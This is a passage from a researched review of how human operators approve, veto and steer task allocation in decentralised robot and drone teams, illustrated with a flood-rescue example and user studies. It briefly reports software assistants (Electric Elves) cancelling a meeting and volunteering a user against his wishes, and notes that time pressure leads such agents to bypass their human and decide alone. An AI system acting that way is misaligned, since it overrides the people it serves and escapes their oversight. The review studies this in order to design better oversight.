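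A robot's impatience grows quickly when no other robot claims a task and slowly while a team-mate reports working on it. With a threshold of 60, for example, a robot gaining 2 points a second would step in after 30 seconds, while one gaining half a point a second would wait two minutes. The slower rate applies only for a limited time, so a robot that keeps announcing a task without finishing it cannot block the others forever. Acquiescence instead makes a robot hand over a task if it has worked on it for long enough and another robot has started it. After a further limit, the robot gives up the task even if no other robot has started it.

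Parker tested the architecture on three small robots, GREEN, BLUE and GOLD, which had to find and move two mock hazardous spills and regularly report progress to a person. In a typical run, GREEN and BLUE moved the spills and GOLD, which had nothing else to do, reported progress. After the experimenters removed BLUE, GOLD took over its spill, and GREEN and GOLD had to interrupt their work to report. The report was only a tune from a buzzer, but the test showed that a robot failure can also change which robots report to the person.

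An operator of such a team could see what each robot is doing and, if the robots transmitted them, their motivation levels. A level close to the threshold would show that a robot might take over a task. But the operator has no future allocation to approve, and the effect of refusing a current one depends on when the operator does so. If the operator orders C to stop its delivery while A is relaying and B is searching, neither will replace C until it gives up its own role, because a busy robot's motivation for other tasks stays at zero. Which one gives up its role first depends on their time limits. In an extended version, L-ALLIANCE, these limits change as the robots measure each other's performance.

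### Roles that emerge from local rules

Response-threshold methods, borrowed from models of social insects, add chance to this kind of takeover. Neglected work produces a growing stimulus $s$, and each robot has a threshold $\theta$ for each task. In a common form of the model, the probability that the robot takes up the task when it next decides is

$$P = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\theta^2}$$

If an unsearched part of the flooded area produces a stimulus of 5, a drone with a threshold of 5 starts searching with probability 0.5, and one with a threshold of 10 with probability 0.2. The operator could see the thresholds and probabilities. If the operator refused one drone the role, the stimulus would rise and the other drones would become more likely to take over, but nobody could predict which one would.

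In hub-colony models, robots leave a common base, explore and return to recruit others. In *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control*, Crandall, Anderson and colleagues (2017) simulated 100 robots that used a model of honeybee behaviour to choose a new base this way. Explorers that found a site returned and "danced" to advertise it, for longer if the site was better. Other robots went to assess it, and once enough of them met at one site, the swarm began to move there. In eight of ten simulated environments, more than half of the robots ended up at the best site. In the other two, 8.8% and 3.3% did, and about 70% settled at a worse one, usually because an adequate site was nearer to the base.

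The swarm's choice of site becomes explicit only near the end, and no robot ever has a plan of which robots will explore or recruit. Crandall and colleagues expect that information about every robot would overwhelm an operator, so they propose a display that shows the directions in which robots have left and the estimated quality of the sites they have found. An operator could use this to guess which site the swarm will choose and intervene before the choice is final.

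Engineers can also train an allocation policy, often a neural network, in simulated missions by reinforcing choices that lead to better team results. Each robot may then run its own copy. Some policies assign tasks to the whole team before any robot moves, while others choose only one robot's next task. With both kinds, the operator could see the choice and often the probability of each option, and the software could block a forbidden option by setting its probability to zero. But the network contains no readable rule for how the other robots will respond, so the best forecast would come from running the policy again in simulation. Barca (2026), in *A review of human swarm interaction*, recommends showing operators confidence scores and warnings of uncertainty. These could help operators decide which choices to question, although they could not tell from a high score what would happen if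 they refused a choice.

### Steering instead of approving

Critics of emergent systems argue that people cannot oversee behaviour that nobody planned. Lujak, Giordani and colleagues (2020) similarly say in *Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation* that nobody can predict a fleet's behaviour with certainty when each vehicle acts on limited local information. The usual reply is that an operator can direct the team without approving each role. Barca lists four ways to do this: selecting a behaviour for the whole swarm, changing the parameters of its rules, guiding a few leaders that the rest follow, or altering the environment, for instance with virtual beacons that attract robots.

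Some evidence supports this reply. Barca reports experiments in which one person used a virtual-reality interface to deploy 100 ground and air robots on urban missions. Grosh and Goodrich (2020), in *Multi-human Management of Robotic Swarms*, cite a foraging study in which people who controlled robots in fine detail did worse than the robots did alone. In another study they cite, people made drones worse at covering an area but better at intercepting intruders, whose intentions they could anticipate. This suggests that people contribute more by judging goals than by assigning individual robots. But Barca notes that most interaction methods have been tried only in simulation or with a few robots.

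Each way of steering has weaknesses. Parameters act through many interactions, so a small change can have unintended effects. Leaders need close attention and are obvious targets for an attacker. Beacons work only if the operator knows more about the area than the robots do, and their strength is hard to set. In an example from Crandall and colleagues, an operator uses a beacon to draw a swarm away from an approaching threat. A beacon that is too weak may let the swarm settle inside the danger zone, while one that is too strong may lead it to choose a poor site beside the beacon and miss a better one further away.

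Crandall and colleagues expect that more human influence will generally make a swarm less able to tolerate faults, including the operator's own mistakes, although they support this only with hypothetical curves. Their preliminary interface therefore lets robots ignore the operator's beacons some of the time, which protects the swarm from bad instructions but weakens good ones equally. In simulations by Grosh and Goodrich, robots ignored a suggestion to visit a site about two thirds of the time. A separate command forced every robot at the base that was considering a site to forget it, but the command worked only once per base. The operator could use it to rule out a destination, but not to decide which robot did what or where the swarm went next.

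Steering can therefore be enough for a search, where it hardly matters which drone checks which roof, but it is a poor substitute for approving a single irreversible action.

| Method | Allocation before the robots act | What the operator could see | What the operator could refuse | Effect of refusing one robot's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEAM | Yes, with a copy on each agent | Commitments and substitutions | A team action or a substitute | Next eligible substitute, or failure of the action |
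| Implicit coordination, distributed Hungarian | Yes, the whole plan on every robot | Plan and scores | Any pairing of robot and role | Computable if all data match, but other roles may change |
| Locker-room agreement | Formations and switching rules on every robot | Rules before launch | A rule, formation or set-play | May leave a gap if team-mates don't know |
| ALLIANCE | No | Current activities and motivation levels | An activity | Who takes over, and when, depends on timers |
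| Thresholds and hub colonies | No | Odds, or the swarm's overall state | A behaviour or a site | Known only as odds, if at all |
| Learned policies | Depends on the design | Choices and their probabilities | An option | Simulation can estimate it |

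## How can an approval or a veto take effect in a distributed team?

In a centralised team, an operator's approval or veto goes to the one computer that holds the plan. The flood team has no such computer, so its designers have to decide which software on which drone will act on the operator's decision. Before the auction, the operator can control the list of tasks or change the scores. Later, the operator can approve the whole plan, approve only the drop, or ban one drone from one role.

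### Where a human decision can enter

The earliest point at which a person can approve or veto a task is before it enters the team's task list. In their batching simulations, Lott and Honary held new tasks in an admission layer before the robots learned of them. The layer was automatic, but a person could do the same job. Admitting a task told the robots where it was, without interrupting their current moves or cancelling their claims. The robots still decided among themselves who would do it, so a person admitting tasks would decide whether the team takes on a job, but not which robot does it or how. During the flood, the operator might notice that two reports of a stranded person concern the same roof and admit only one.

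The gate works only if every task passes through it. A drone that finds a person on its own would have to submit the new task to the operator instead of bidding on it immediately. Waiting for batches of four delayed rare tasks by at least 20 seconds on average, and an operator who took about as long to admit each task might cause a similar delay. With HIPC, a 10-second limit on the wait cut the added delay to about 7 seconds. A human gate with such a limit would admit tasks that nobody had looked at, so the operator would have a veto rather than an approval.

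The operator can also change the scores or the constraints on them. A score change influences the auction without determining its result, and small changes can have large effects. If the operator takes one point off C's carrier score, C and A tie at 9. If ties go to A, a new auction makes A the carrier, B the relay and C the searcher, so all three drones change roles. A bonus for doing two tasks together could stop the auction from settling, because it breaks the condition of diminishing gains.

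A hard constraint, such as no drops near power lines, removes options, so it is more predictable than a measure that only makes them less attractive. It binds every drone that has received it but leaves all choices within the limit to the team. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich doubt that people can take an active part in decentralised decisions, but they accept that operators can set constraints in advance and review actions afterwards.

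An operator who approves a settled plan sees which robot holds each role and agrees to the whole allocation, but not to the exact route or the moment of the drop. The approval covers only the plan as it stood, so if the robots later reassign roles, it is unclear whether the approval still applies.

Requiring approval only for the irreversible step avoids much of this trouble. The drones swap roles freely, and whichever one carries the kit requests the operator's approval before releasing it. The request specifies one drone, one roof and one moment, so there is little doubt about what the operator has approved. But the operator has no say over which drones search or relay, and the request comes only when the drone is already over the roof and its battery is running down.

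This arrangement also answers the claim that nobody can be in the loop of a decentralised team. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich apply "in the loop" to single functions as well as whole systems, so a human can be in the loop for the drop but not for the rest of the team's work. Their objection applies more strongly to an operator who wants to approve every role change as it happens.

The software for such a gate can be separate from the auction. In the benchmark by Lott and Honary, the allocation method only chooses a robot's next target, and a shared software layer handles movement and safety. Before each move, a robot announces the cell it intends to enter and waits briefly. If another robot occupies or claims that cell, the first robot does not enter it. A human gate could use the same layer to hold back a drop, whichever allocation method chose the carrier.

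The last entry point is a veto on one pairing of robot and role, such as C as carrier. The robots then choose the replacement.

### An approval for a plan that no longer exists

Approvals and vetoes can both go wrong even when every drone follows its rules and every message arrives. The two cases below are original derivations from the flood team's scores and the published auction rules, not experimental results.

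Suppose the operator is connected to A during the CBAA auction. After round 1, A's list shows A as carrier with a bid of 9. The operator approves A's drop. In round 2, C's bid of 10 reaches A through B, and A gives up the role. The operator has now approved a drop by a drone that is no longer the carrier.

The software could transfer the approval to C, but the operator would then have authorised a drone that was not on the screen. It could instead have A treat the approval as an order to keep the role, which would leave the team with two carriers until the message reaches C. C could then give up the role and search while B relays, for a total score of 19 instead of 20. The software could also let the approval lapse. Nothing dangerous would happen, but the operator would have to answer again.

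Waiting for the auction to finish would prevent the problem, but no drone can tell from its own list when the auction is over. Even a person who could read all three lists might think it was over too early, because the lists match exactly after round 2, with C as carrier and B as relay, while A still has no role and is about to bid.

One remedy is that the operator's screen could withhold the plan until the convergence bound has passed. The flood team needs at most six rounds, so if a round takes half a second, the wait would be three seconds. The wait grows with the team. With 50 tasks to assign and a network diameter of four, the bound is 200 rounds, or 20 seconds at a tenth of a second each. The bound also assumes that the scores stay the same and that the drones exchange lists in step. Lujak and colleagues consider this synchronization hard to enforce without a central controller.

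Another remedy is termination detection, in which the robots establish that none of them has anything left to change. The method in *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* stops when no robot proposes a new action and all senders agree on a conflict-free allocation. Both conditions matter because senders can agree on such an allocation while a robot still has a bid to make, as A does in the flood team after round 2.

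A simple counter could spread this information through the flood team. Each drone sets its counter to zero in any round in which it bids or its list changes. Otherwise, it adds one to the lowest counter that it or any neighbour held in the previous round. Once a drone's counter exceeds the network diameter, at least one round must have passed in which no drone changed anything. If the drones exchange lists in step and the scores stay the same, the auction is then over. The last change in the flood auction comes in round 4, so the counters exceed two in round 7, one round later than the bound. The counter helps a larger team much more. If the team with 50 tasks settled after 20 rounds, its robots could detect this by round 25 rather than waiting until round 200.

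Some teams never settle on a plan. For one part of their benchmark, Lott and Honary used an observer program that could read all the robots' plans at once. It counted an allocation as stable if it was complete and free of conflicts, stayed the same for three checks in a row, and then did not change for ten more rounds. They tested five methods on 100 layouts with ten targets and perfect communication, running each trial for at most 500 rounds. Only 68 of the layouts led to a stable allocation under all five methods. HIPC and a method based on the Hungarian procedure settled in every ten-target condition, so whether the operator ever gets a finished plan to approve depends partly on the method.

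A third remedy lets the plan change but ties each approval to one version of it. The software computes a short code from the allocation, and the operator's approval includes that code. Just before the drop, the drone compares it with the code of its current plan. If they differ, the drone must request approval again. Comparing codes is safer than numbering the versions, because two drones could give different plans the same number.

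The designer still has to choose what the code covers. If it covers the whole allocation, an approval for C's drop becomes void when A and B swap the relay and searcher roles, even though the swap doesn't affect the drop. The operator would then get the same question again and might start to answer without looking. A narrower code could cover only the drone, the person, the roof and a deadline for the drop. The approval would then stay valid after harmless changes but lapse if the carrier role passed to A. However, a drone that hasn't received the news that it lost its role could still act on an old approval.

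### What a veto leaves to the robots

Suppose the auction has settled on C as carrier, A as relay and B as searcher, and the operator then bars C from the carrier role. C receives the veto and stops its delivery, but the team's next step depends on the allocation software.

Under CBAA's maximum rule, C's old bid of 10 stays on the lists of A and B. C is free to take another role and bids 4 for searcher, which beats B's bid of 3. B then needs a new role, but its bid of 8 for carrier loses to C's old 10, and its bid of 6 for relay loses to A's 7. The team ends up with a relay, a searcher and an idle drone, and nobody brings the kit to the person on the roof. If C deletes the old bid only from its own list, B's next message restores it. A release message from C would clear the entry.

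CBBA's resets and timestamps solve this problem if C also stops bidding for the carrier role. C clears its claim and takes over as searcher with its bid of 4. This leaves B without a role, so B takes the open carrier role with a bid of 8. A keeps the relay role throughout. The repair takes two rounds after the veto reaches C.

The team could instead cancel all claims and hold a new auction without C as a candidate for carrier. A would then win the carrier role with 9, B the relay role with 6 and C the searcher role with 4. The table compares the outcomes.

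| Situation | A | B | C | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the veto | Relay | Searcher | Carrier | 20 |
| CBAA, old bid remains | Relay | No role | Searcher | 11 |
| CBBA, repair of the old plan | Relay | Carrier | Searcher | 19 |
| New auction for all roles | Carrier | Relay | Searcher | 19 |

The repair and the new auction both score 19, so the operator has no reason to prefer either on total score. But the repair gives the kit to B and changes two drones' roles, while the new auction gives it to A and changes all three. The operator refused one assignment and approved none of the new ones, and a software setting that the operator may never have seen determines which drone will make the irreversible drop.

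This may not matter if the operator objected to C, perhaps because its release mechanism looked damaged. But if the roof was the problem, both new plans defeat the purpose of the veto. The operator's screen should therefore prompt the operator to specify what the veto covers. A ban on the drone rules out only that drone for this delivery, a ban on the delivery removes the task from every drone's list, and a hold keeps the carrier role empty until the operator approves a replacement. A hold gives the operator the most control, but the person on the roof has to wait longer.

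Designers can also combine the veto with approval of the drop. B or A would then take over the delivery and fly to the roof without asking, but would need the operator's separate approval before releasing the kit. The team loses little time, and no drone makes an irreversible drop merely because the operator refused another drone.

A ban also needs a stated end. If C's ban expires unnoticed, C could win the role back the next time the team reopens the bidding, because its score of 10 still beats A's and B's. If the ban never expires, C stays excluded even after the reason for the veto is gone.

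### Whether the veto arrives before the drop

A veto is useful only if it reaches the right drone before the irreversible step. If $T_{detect}$ is the time until the operator notices the proposed action, $T_{decide}$ the time to decide, and $T_{link}$ the delay on the operator link, the veto arrives in time if

$$T_{detect} + T_{decide} + T_{link} + h\,\Delta < T_{irr}$$

Here $h$ is the number of hops from the drone that receives the veto to the drone that must stop, $\Delta$ is the duration of each round of team communication, and $T_{irr}$ is the time from the announcement of the action to the irreversible step.

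Suppose C announces its drop 20 seconds ahead. The operator notices after 6 seconds, takes 8 more to decide, and sends a veto that takes 1 second to reach the team. If the operator can reach only A, the veto needs two more hops, from A to B and then to C. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Case | Notice | Decide | Operator link | Team hops | Total | Result with 20 s available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
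| Operator reaches C directly | 6 s | 8 s | 1 s | 0 s | 15 s | 5 s to spare |
| Through A, 0.5 s per round | 6 s | 8 s | 1 s | 1 s | 16 s | 4 s to spare |
| Through A, 4 s per round | 6 s | 8 s | 1 s | 8 s | 23 s | 3 s late |
| Through A, 0.5 s per round, operator busy | 12 s | 8 s | 1 s | 1 s | 22 s | 2 s late |

On a good network, nearly all of the delay before an approval or veto takes effect is the time the person takes to respond. Messages in Lott and Honary's simulations took about 40 milliseconds, so two hops would add less than a tenth of a second. Team communication becomes the main problem only when links are slow or intermittent. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether operators can notice and decide within such time limits.

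The receiving drone can also add a delay. In the batching simulations, a robot finished its current move, which took about 1.6 seconds, before running its allocation software, and it stored any messages that arrived during the calculation until the next one. If a drone handled a veto like any other allocation message, it could drop the kit before it read the veto. The veto should therefore go directly to the software that controls the release mechanism. The drone can stop before the team works out a new allocation, so the two rounds of repair in the flood example do not count towards the deadline.

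The condition is harder to meet if roles can change while the operator is deciding. Suppose C's battery runs down and A, which is already close to the roof, takes over as carrier. A veto addressed to C would then stop the wrong drone. The operator can avoid this by addressing the veto to whichever drone is the carrier, but the veto then has to reach every drone that might take that role. B is a better entry point than A because it is one hop from every other drone, while A is two hops from the farthest. A may also be only five seconds from its drop when it takes over, so each new carrier has to announce its drop and allow the full 20 seconds again.

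An approval goes through the same steps, but a late approval only delays the action. If the operator's yes takes 23 seconds, C drops the kit three seconds later than it could have, whereas a no that takes 23 seconds arrives when the kit is already on the roof.

### Handing the decision over and taking it back

The timing condition treats the 20 seconds as fixed, but a drone with enough battery could circle the roof to give the operator longer. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes a way to plan such delays, called a transfer-of-control strategy. It is a planned sequence of steps that determines who makes a decision. Some steps pass the decision to a person or back to the machine. Others, written $\mathcal{D}$, change the team's arrangements to allow more time for the decision, usually with some drawback.

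In their notation, $H(5)A$ means the machine asks a human, waits up to five minutes, and then decides for itself if no answer has come. $H$ alone means it waits indefinitely, as under a pure approval rule. $H\mathcal{D}HA$ means it asks, delays the joint activity, leaves the decision with the human for a while longer, and finally decides for itself. A timed veto is a special case of $HA$ in which the machine has already decided to act. In general, the machine might decide after waiting not to act, so C could return to base with the kit if nobody answered.

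Scerri and colleagues developed the idea after simpler rules failed in Electric Elves, a system of software assistants that managed their research group's meetings. Each assistant, called Friday, acted for one person and coordinated with the others through STEAM, the teamwork model that also ran simulated helicopters. At first, a Friday that had passed a decision to its user waited indefinitely for an answer, while the other participants sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a fixed five-minute limit, after which Friday decided alone. One Friday mistakenly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the limit ran out, and another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. A third delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

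Their remedy was to compare the expected value of different strategies. If $P(t)$ is the probability density of an answer at time $t$, $Q_H$ and $Q_A$ are the expected quality of the human's and the machine's decisions, and $W(t)$ is the cost to the team of having waited until $t$, then asking a human and taking the decision back at time $T$ is worth

$$EU_{HA} = \int_0^T P(t)\,[Q_H(t)-W(t)]\,dt + [Q_A(T)-W(T)]\int_T^\infty P(t)\,dt$$

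The first part covers answers that arrive in time, and the second covers the case in which the machine has to decide.

In the flood example, suppose the operator's decision is worth 10, C's own decision is worth 4, and each second of waiting reduces the value by 0.2. The operator takes 10 seconds to answer on average, with the same chance of an answer in every second. The expected value is 4 if C decides at once, about 7.5 if it asks and takes the decision back after 20 seconds without an answer, and 8 if it waits as long as necessary. This fits one of the general results that Scerri and colleagues derive, which is that a machine should not take back a decision it has handed over if the loss from waiting does not accelerate and the chance of an answer stays constant. Otherwise, it should take the decision back once the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the advantage of a human decision.

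The chance of getting an answer over a radio link may not stay constant during the wait. After a minute of silence, a broken link is a more likely explanation than a slow operator, so the expected benefit of waiting falls. Waiting may also become much riskier once C's battery nears the level it needs to fly home.

A delay helps most when the chance of an answer is moderate. It is wasted if the chance is very low and unnecessary if the chance is very high, because the answer would have come soon anyway. For a small meeting, the model estimated a value of 41.9 for asking a user in the office and then taking the decision back, compared with 14.8 for deciding alone. Adding a delay raised the value only to 42.05. When the user was away from the department and took about an hour to answer, the delay reduced the value from 31.4 to 28.0. Waiting indefinitely had a negative value in every case the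 researchers calculated.

The strategies worked well in daily use. Ten people relied on the assistants between June and December 2000, and Scerri and colleagues report that none of the earlier serious mistakes recurred after the change. The system also auctioned the role of presenter at research meetings and had to choose when to close the bidding. The software closed five of the seven listed auctions, and a person decided the other two because of exceptional circumstances, such as a first-time visitor. A simple rule of asking the team leader and then taking the decision back closed the auctions at nearly the same times as the full planning software. These results show that people and software can share the assignment of a role, but the auctions ran for days and users took about two days to answer, so they don't show that it can be done within seconds.

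The method has a disadvantage in emergencies. As the researchers raised the penalty for keeping the team waiting, the assistant at first asked its user more often, then less often. When the penalty was very high, it decided alone, even though its decisions were poor, because asking risked a slow answer. A drone that followed the same logic would be most likely to bypass the operator when someone was in immediate danger, which is also when a wrong drop could do the most harm.

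Users of Electric Elves could prevent this with constraints that forbade or required certain actions or situations, regardless of the calculation's result. One constraint stopped an assistant from acting alone five minutes before a meeting if it had already told the others whether its user would attend. The operator of the flood team could likewise let the drones take back decisions about searching and relaying but never about the drop.

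Such a constraint also limits what a drone may do earlier. In the planning method that Scerri and colleagues describe, if constraints rule out every action in some situation, the machine must avoid that situation and any earlier step that might lead to it. If C may not drop the kit without approval, and may not circle or fly home once its battery falls below a set level, it may set out only if it has enough charge to wait for an answer and return if none comes.

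## Can people keep up with the reassignments?

Even if a drone has enough charge to wait for an answer, its operator must have time to give one. The time needed depends on how often the plan changes and how much of it the operator has to check. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied this by putting one person in charge of a simulated team that divided its tasks with CBBA, the auction in which each robot bids for several tasks.

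### Four vehicles and a prompt every 30 seconds

Their simulator, OPS-USERS, gave the operator a helicopter drone, a fixed-wing drone, an uncrewed boat and an armed drone. The team had to search an area, track moving targets and destroy hostile ones. A computer at the ground station proposed a list of tasks, which the operator had to approve before the vehicles received it. The vehicles then auctioned the tasks among themselves and could swap them without the operator's approval. The operator also had to identify each target and approve every weapon launch. In the terms of the flood example, people decided which tasks to admit and whether to take the irreversible step, while the robots decided which of them held each role.

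Cummings, Clare and Hart varied how often the system asked the operator to consider a new plan in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (2010). *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, describes the design. After about half an hour of training, 31 participants each ran three ten-minute missions, with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. A button turned green and a sound played when a better schedule was available. The planner could produce one about every ten seconds, so the experimenters held new schedules back until the next prompt was due. Operators could accept the proposal, test the effect of adding other tasks, or keep the current schedule.

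*Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) found that rapid replanning raised operators' workload and made the whole system perform worse. Only nine of the 31 participants consistently followed the instruction to evaluate a new plan when prompted. The others ignored some or all of the prompts and performed significantly worse. In surveys after the missions, about 35% of participants said the planner frustrated them. The nine who cooperated played more video games than average and had no military experience. These differences may partly explain why they did better, and the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of answering the prompts.

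One remedy is to let operators set the pace. Clare, Maere and Cummings gave 29 people a dial to set the time between prompts, from 1 to 360 seconds, and an option to turn the prompts off. Each person ran three 15-minute missions, which started with intervals of 30, 45 and 120 seconds. Operators used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions, but the starting value had a strong influence. The median of the average intervals was 30 seconds in missions that started at 30, 45 seconds in those that started at 45, and about 93 seconds in those that started at 120. Missions that started with more frequent prompts also went significantly worse. A default can therefore determine much of the workload even when operators are free to change it.

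An earlier summary of work with adjustable prompts, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Maere and Clare, 2010), reports that operators favoured particular intervals, whichever one they started with. This is hard to reconcile with the medians. The summary also reports that more replanning led to more destroyed targets but poorer tracking, so the best interval may depend on which part of the mission matters most.

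### What the operator added to the plan

Cummings, How and colleagues also asked whether human guidance improved on the planner's own proposals. They compared the nine cooperative participants with one operator who played a perfectly obedient human. This operator accepted every proposal, usually within half a second, never created a search task, and completed 27 missions, nine at each prompt interval.

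| Measure | Nine cooperative operators compared with the obedient one |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds; no significant difference at 120 seconds |
| Targets found | At least 20% more at every interval, and up to 50% more |
| Time that targets were tracked | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

The cooperative operators changed about 30% of the proposed plans. Each vehicle planned its search only four waypoints ahead, so the operators could send vehicles to remote areas they would otherwise have neglected. Tracking depended on rapid calculation, and people did not measurably improve it. The operators helped by judging where and when to search, without choosing which vehicle went.

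The 50% figure describes a favourable case, because the researchers selected the nine people after the experiment for performing better than the other 22. They then compared these nine with a single obedient operator. The result shows what a willing and capable operator can add, but an average operator might add much less. Even these nine searched less area and found fewer targets when prompted every 30 seconds than when prompted every 120 seconds.

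The operators were busy for 44% of the mission on average. Earlier research had found that performance can drop significantly once people are busy more than 70% of the time, so the operators had capacity to spare. But they had only four vehicles to supervise, and the measure left out the time they spent watching the screen.

### Setting the goals instead of the assignments

In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues let operators change the planner's goals. This is the entry point where a person adjusts the scores and leaves the rest to the auction. The planner could prioritize five goals: covering area, carrying out the operator's own search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. Thirty participants each used one of three interfaces. One had fixed goals, another allowed one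 priority at a time, and the third allowed any combination. Each participant ran two 20-minute missions, one with constant instructions and one with instructions that changed every five minutes.

The interfaces made no significant difference to overall mission performance, but people who could combine goals answered questions about the mission more accurately than the other two groups and rated their own performance and confidence higher. They also answered two questions during the changing mission faster than the fixed-goal group, which suggests they had some spare attention.

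People using the single-priority interface found more targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when finding targets was the main instruction. But they changed the planner's priorities an average of 28.3 times per mission, compared with 12.4 times for people who could combine goals. Three of them destroyed a hostile target while the instructions forbade it, which nobody in the other groups did. The researchers could not tell whether inexperience, training or the interface caused this, but they suspect that the frequent adjustments made errors more likely.

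Every weapon launch in this simulator needed the operator's approval, which is meant to protect irreversible steps. The three forbidden strikes still happened because the operator approved them by mistake. In the flood, requiring approval before each drop would likewise stop a drone from acting alone, but a hurried operator could still approve the wrong roof.

### One commander and more than 100 robots

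The largest test took place in mock towns on US military training grounds, under OFFSET, a programme funded by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured the workload of two commanders at the final exercise in November 2021. On the study's main days, one commander at a time used a virtual-reality headset to supervise more than 80 real drones and ground robots and at least 30 simulated ones.

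Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and an algorithm estimated overall workload every five seconds. It classified 3.2% of 12,181 usable estimates as overload, or about 390 estimates covering a little over half an hour in total. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the longest unbroken overload in one part of the exercise lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds. Adams says in the article that the commanders crossed the threshold frequently, but only for a few minutes at a time, and still completed their missions. The longest overload was brief relative to a shift of up to three and a half hours, but it would cover ten consecutive veto windows for an operator with 20 seconds to veto each drop.

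The commanders could supervise so many robots because they made few decisions about individual ones. They loaded a mission plan that the team had written beforehand and triggered its phases when conditions seemed right. They then added "tactics", such as surveying a building or searching inside it. A commander could name the vehicles for a tactic or let a central dispatcher pick suitable ones nearby. Drones with low batteries could swap with others automatically, and robots put out of action by simulated enemies withdrew without an order. So the study is evidence that people can supervise more than 100 robots by setting goals and standing limits. It did not test decentralised allocation, and nobody had to approve every reassignment.

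The workload figures have weaknesses too. The commanders could not wear an eye tracker under the headset, so Adams and colleagues used an average from a model of a different task for visual workload, although the commander's job was largely visual. The noise meter failed during every shift. Both commanders had also helped develop the system and worked on the project since 2017. The workload figures also don't show how often the commanders would have noticed a bad assignment.

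### Sharing the work

The single commander had help from other team members, who watched for safety problems in the field and changed batteries, and from the experimenter, who relayed radio messages that needed a reply. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an OFFSET team that divided the human work into five roles. The swarm commander set objectives and adjusted the plan without commanding the robots directly. A swarm operator kept track of the situation and advised the commander. The other roles were a "swarm health engineer", a field operations officer and field support staff. The team arrived at this division over five large field experiments, but the description does not compare it with another way of sharing the work.

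Two commanders deployed the swarm together in the last shift, but Adams and colleagues recorded no workload data for it.

A team can divide human supervision by area or by type of decision. If two operators each take half of the flooded district, every drone has an obvious supervisor until a reassignment sends it across the boundary. If one operator handles searching and relaying while the other approves drops, nobody has to hand over a drone, but the person approving a drop may not know why the carrier changed. The software also needs a rule for conflicting decisions, such as when one operator vetoes drone C as carrier a second before the other approves its drop.

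### When the number of robots changes

A reassignment often follows the loss or arrival of a robot, which also changes how much the operator has to watch. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested the effect of such changes on workload with 34 people in two online studies. Participants watched seven-second clips of drones in four colours flying across a map. One drone disappeared partway through each clip, and participants reported its colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7. The number of drones ranged from 4 to 24 and could change between clips.

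Small changes in the number of drones had little effect on accuracy but affected how hard the task felt. Compared with when the number stayed the same, people tended to rate a clip as equally or more demanding after one with two more drones, and as equally or less demanding after one with two fewer. With changes of eight drones, these differences in workload began to disappear, while accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases.

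Hunt and colleagues attribute the pattern to a mental "reset" after a large change and say that the pattern supports their third hypothesis. But that hypothesis originally predicted that larger jumps would push workload further from the baseline, and the ratings moved closer to it. The finding that operators still feel some of the larger team's workload after a small loss is better supported. If a failed drone also triggers a round of role changes, the operator may have to judge them while still feeling that strain. However, the participants only watched for a missing drone, which software could usually do, and never had to judge a plan.

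### When waiting helps the robots

An operator can also make matters worse by intervening too soon. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012), Walker, Nunnally and colleagues studied 21 people who each guided 40 simulated robots in a search for 40 hidden targets. Each robot interpreted the operator's broadcast direction with some error, then averaged its heading with its neighbours' until the group moved the same way. Each new direction brought the errors back. The researchers use "neglect benevolence" to mean the possible benefit of leaving a swarm alone for a while after a command so its behaviour can settle.

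Each participant worked without a delay, with a delay of 10 seconds in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be. The table gives the averages.

| Condition | Targets found | Direction commands | Connectivity of the swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 19.9 | 27.8 | 0.084 |
| 10 s each way | 16.7 | 17.8 | 0.111 |
| 10 s each way with prediction | 18.9 | 18.9 | 0.116 |

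Connectivity measures how well the robots stayed together. The delay made people wait to see what their last command had done, so they gave fewer commands and the swarm stayed more cohesive, but they also found fewer targets. With the predictive display, the number of targets found no longer differed significantly from the condition without delay. Walker and colleagues take the better cohesion as support for neglect benevolence, but their data show a trade-off between cohesion and targets found more than a general advantage of waiting. Some operators let the headings settle and others concentrated on keeping the group together, and both strategies worked.

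The auction has a similar settling time, and an operator who changes a score while drones are still bidding may restart negotiations that would have ended a few rounds later. It makes sense to wait until the bidding stops when assigning searchers and relays, but waiting before a drop uses up the time in which a veto can still work. A predictive display would also be harder to build for roles than for positions. Walker and colleagues only had to extend each robot's current path in a straight line, whereas a display that forecasts roles would have to run the next auction in advance with the robots' own data.

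### When the operator doesn't check

None of these experiments tested approval against veto on the same team, but the OPS-USERS results suggest how the two might differ. When participants ignored a prompt, the vehicles kept working through the last list they had approved. New tasks had to wait and the mission suffered, but no unapproved list took effect. Under a veto rule, ignoring a prompt would have put the new list into effect. Since 22 of the 31 participants ignored at least some prompts, most would have let through lists they had not evaluated.

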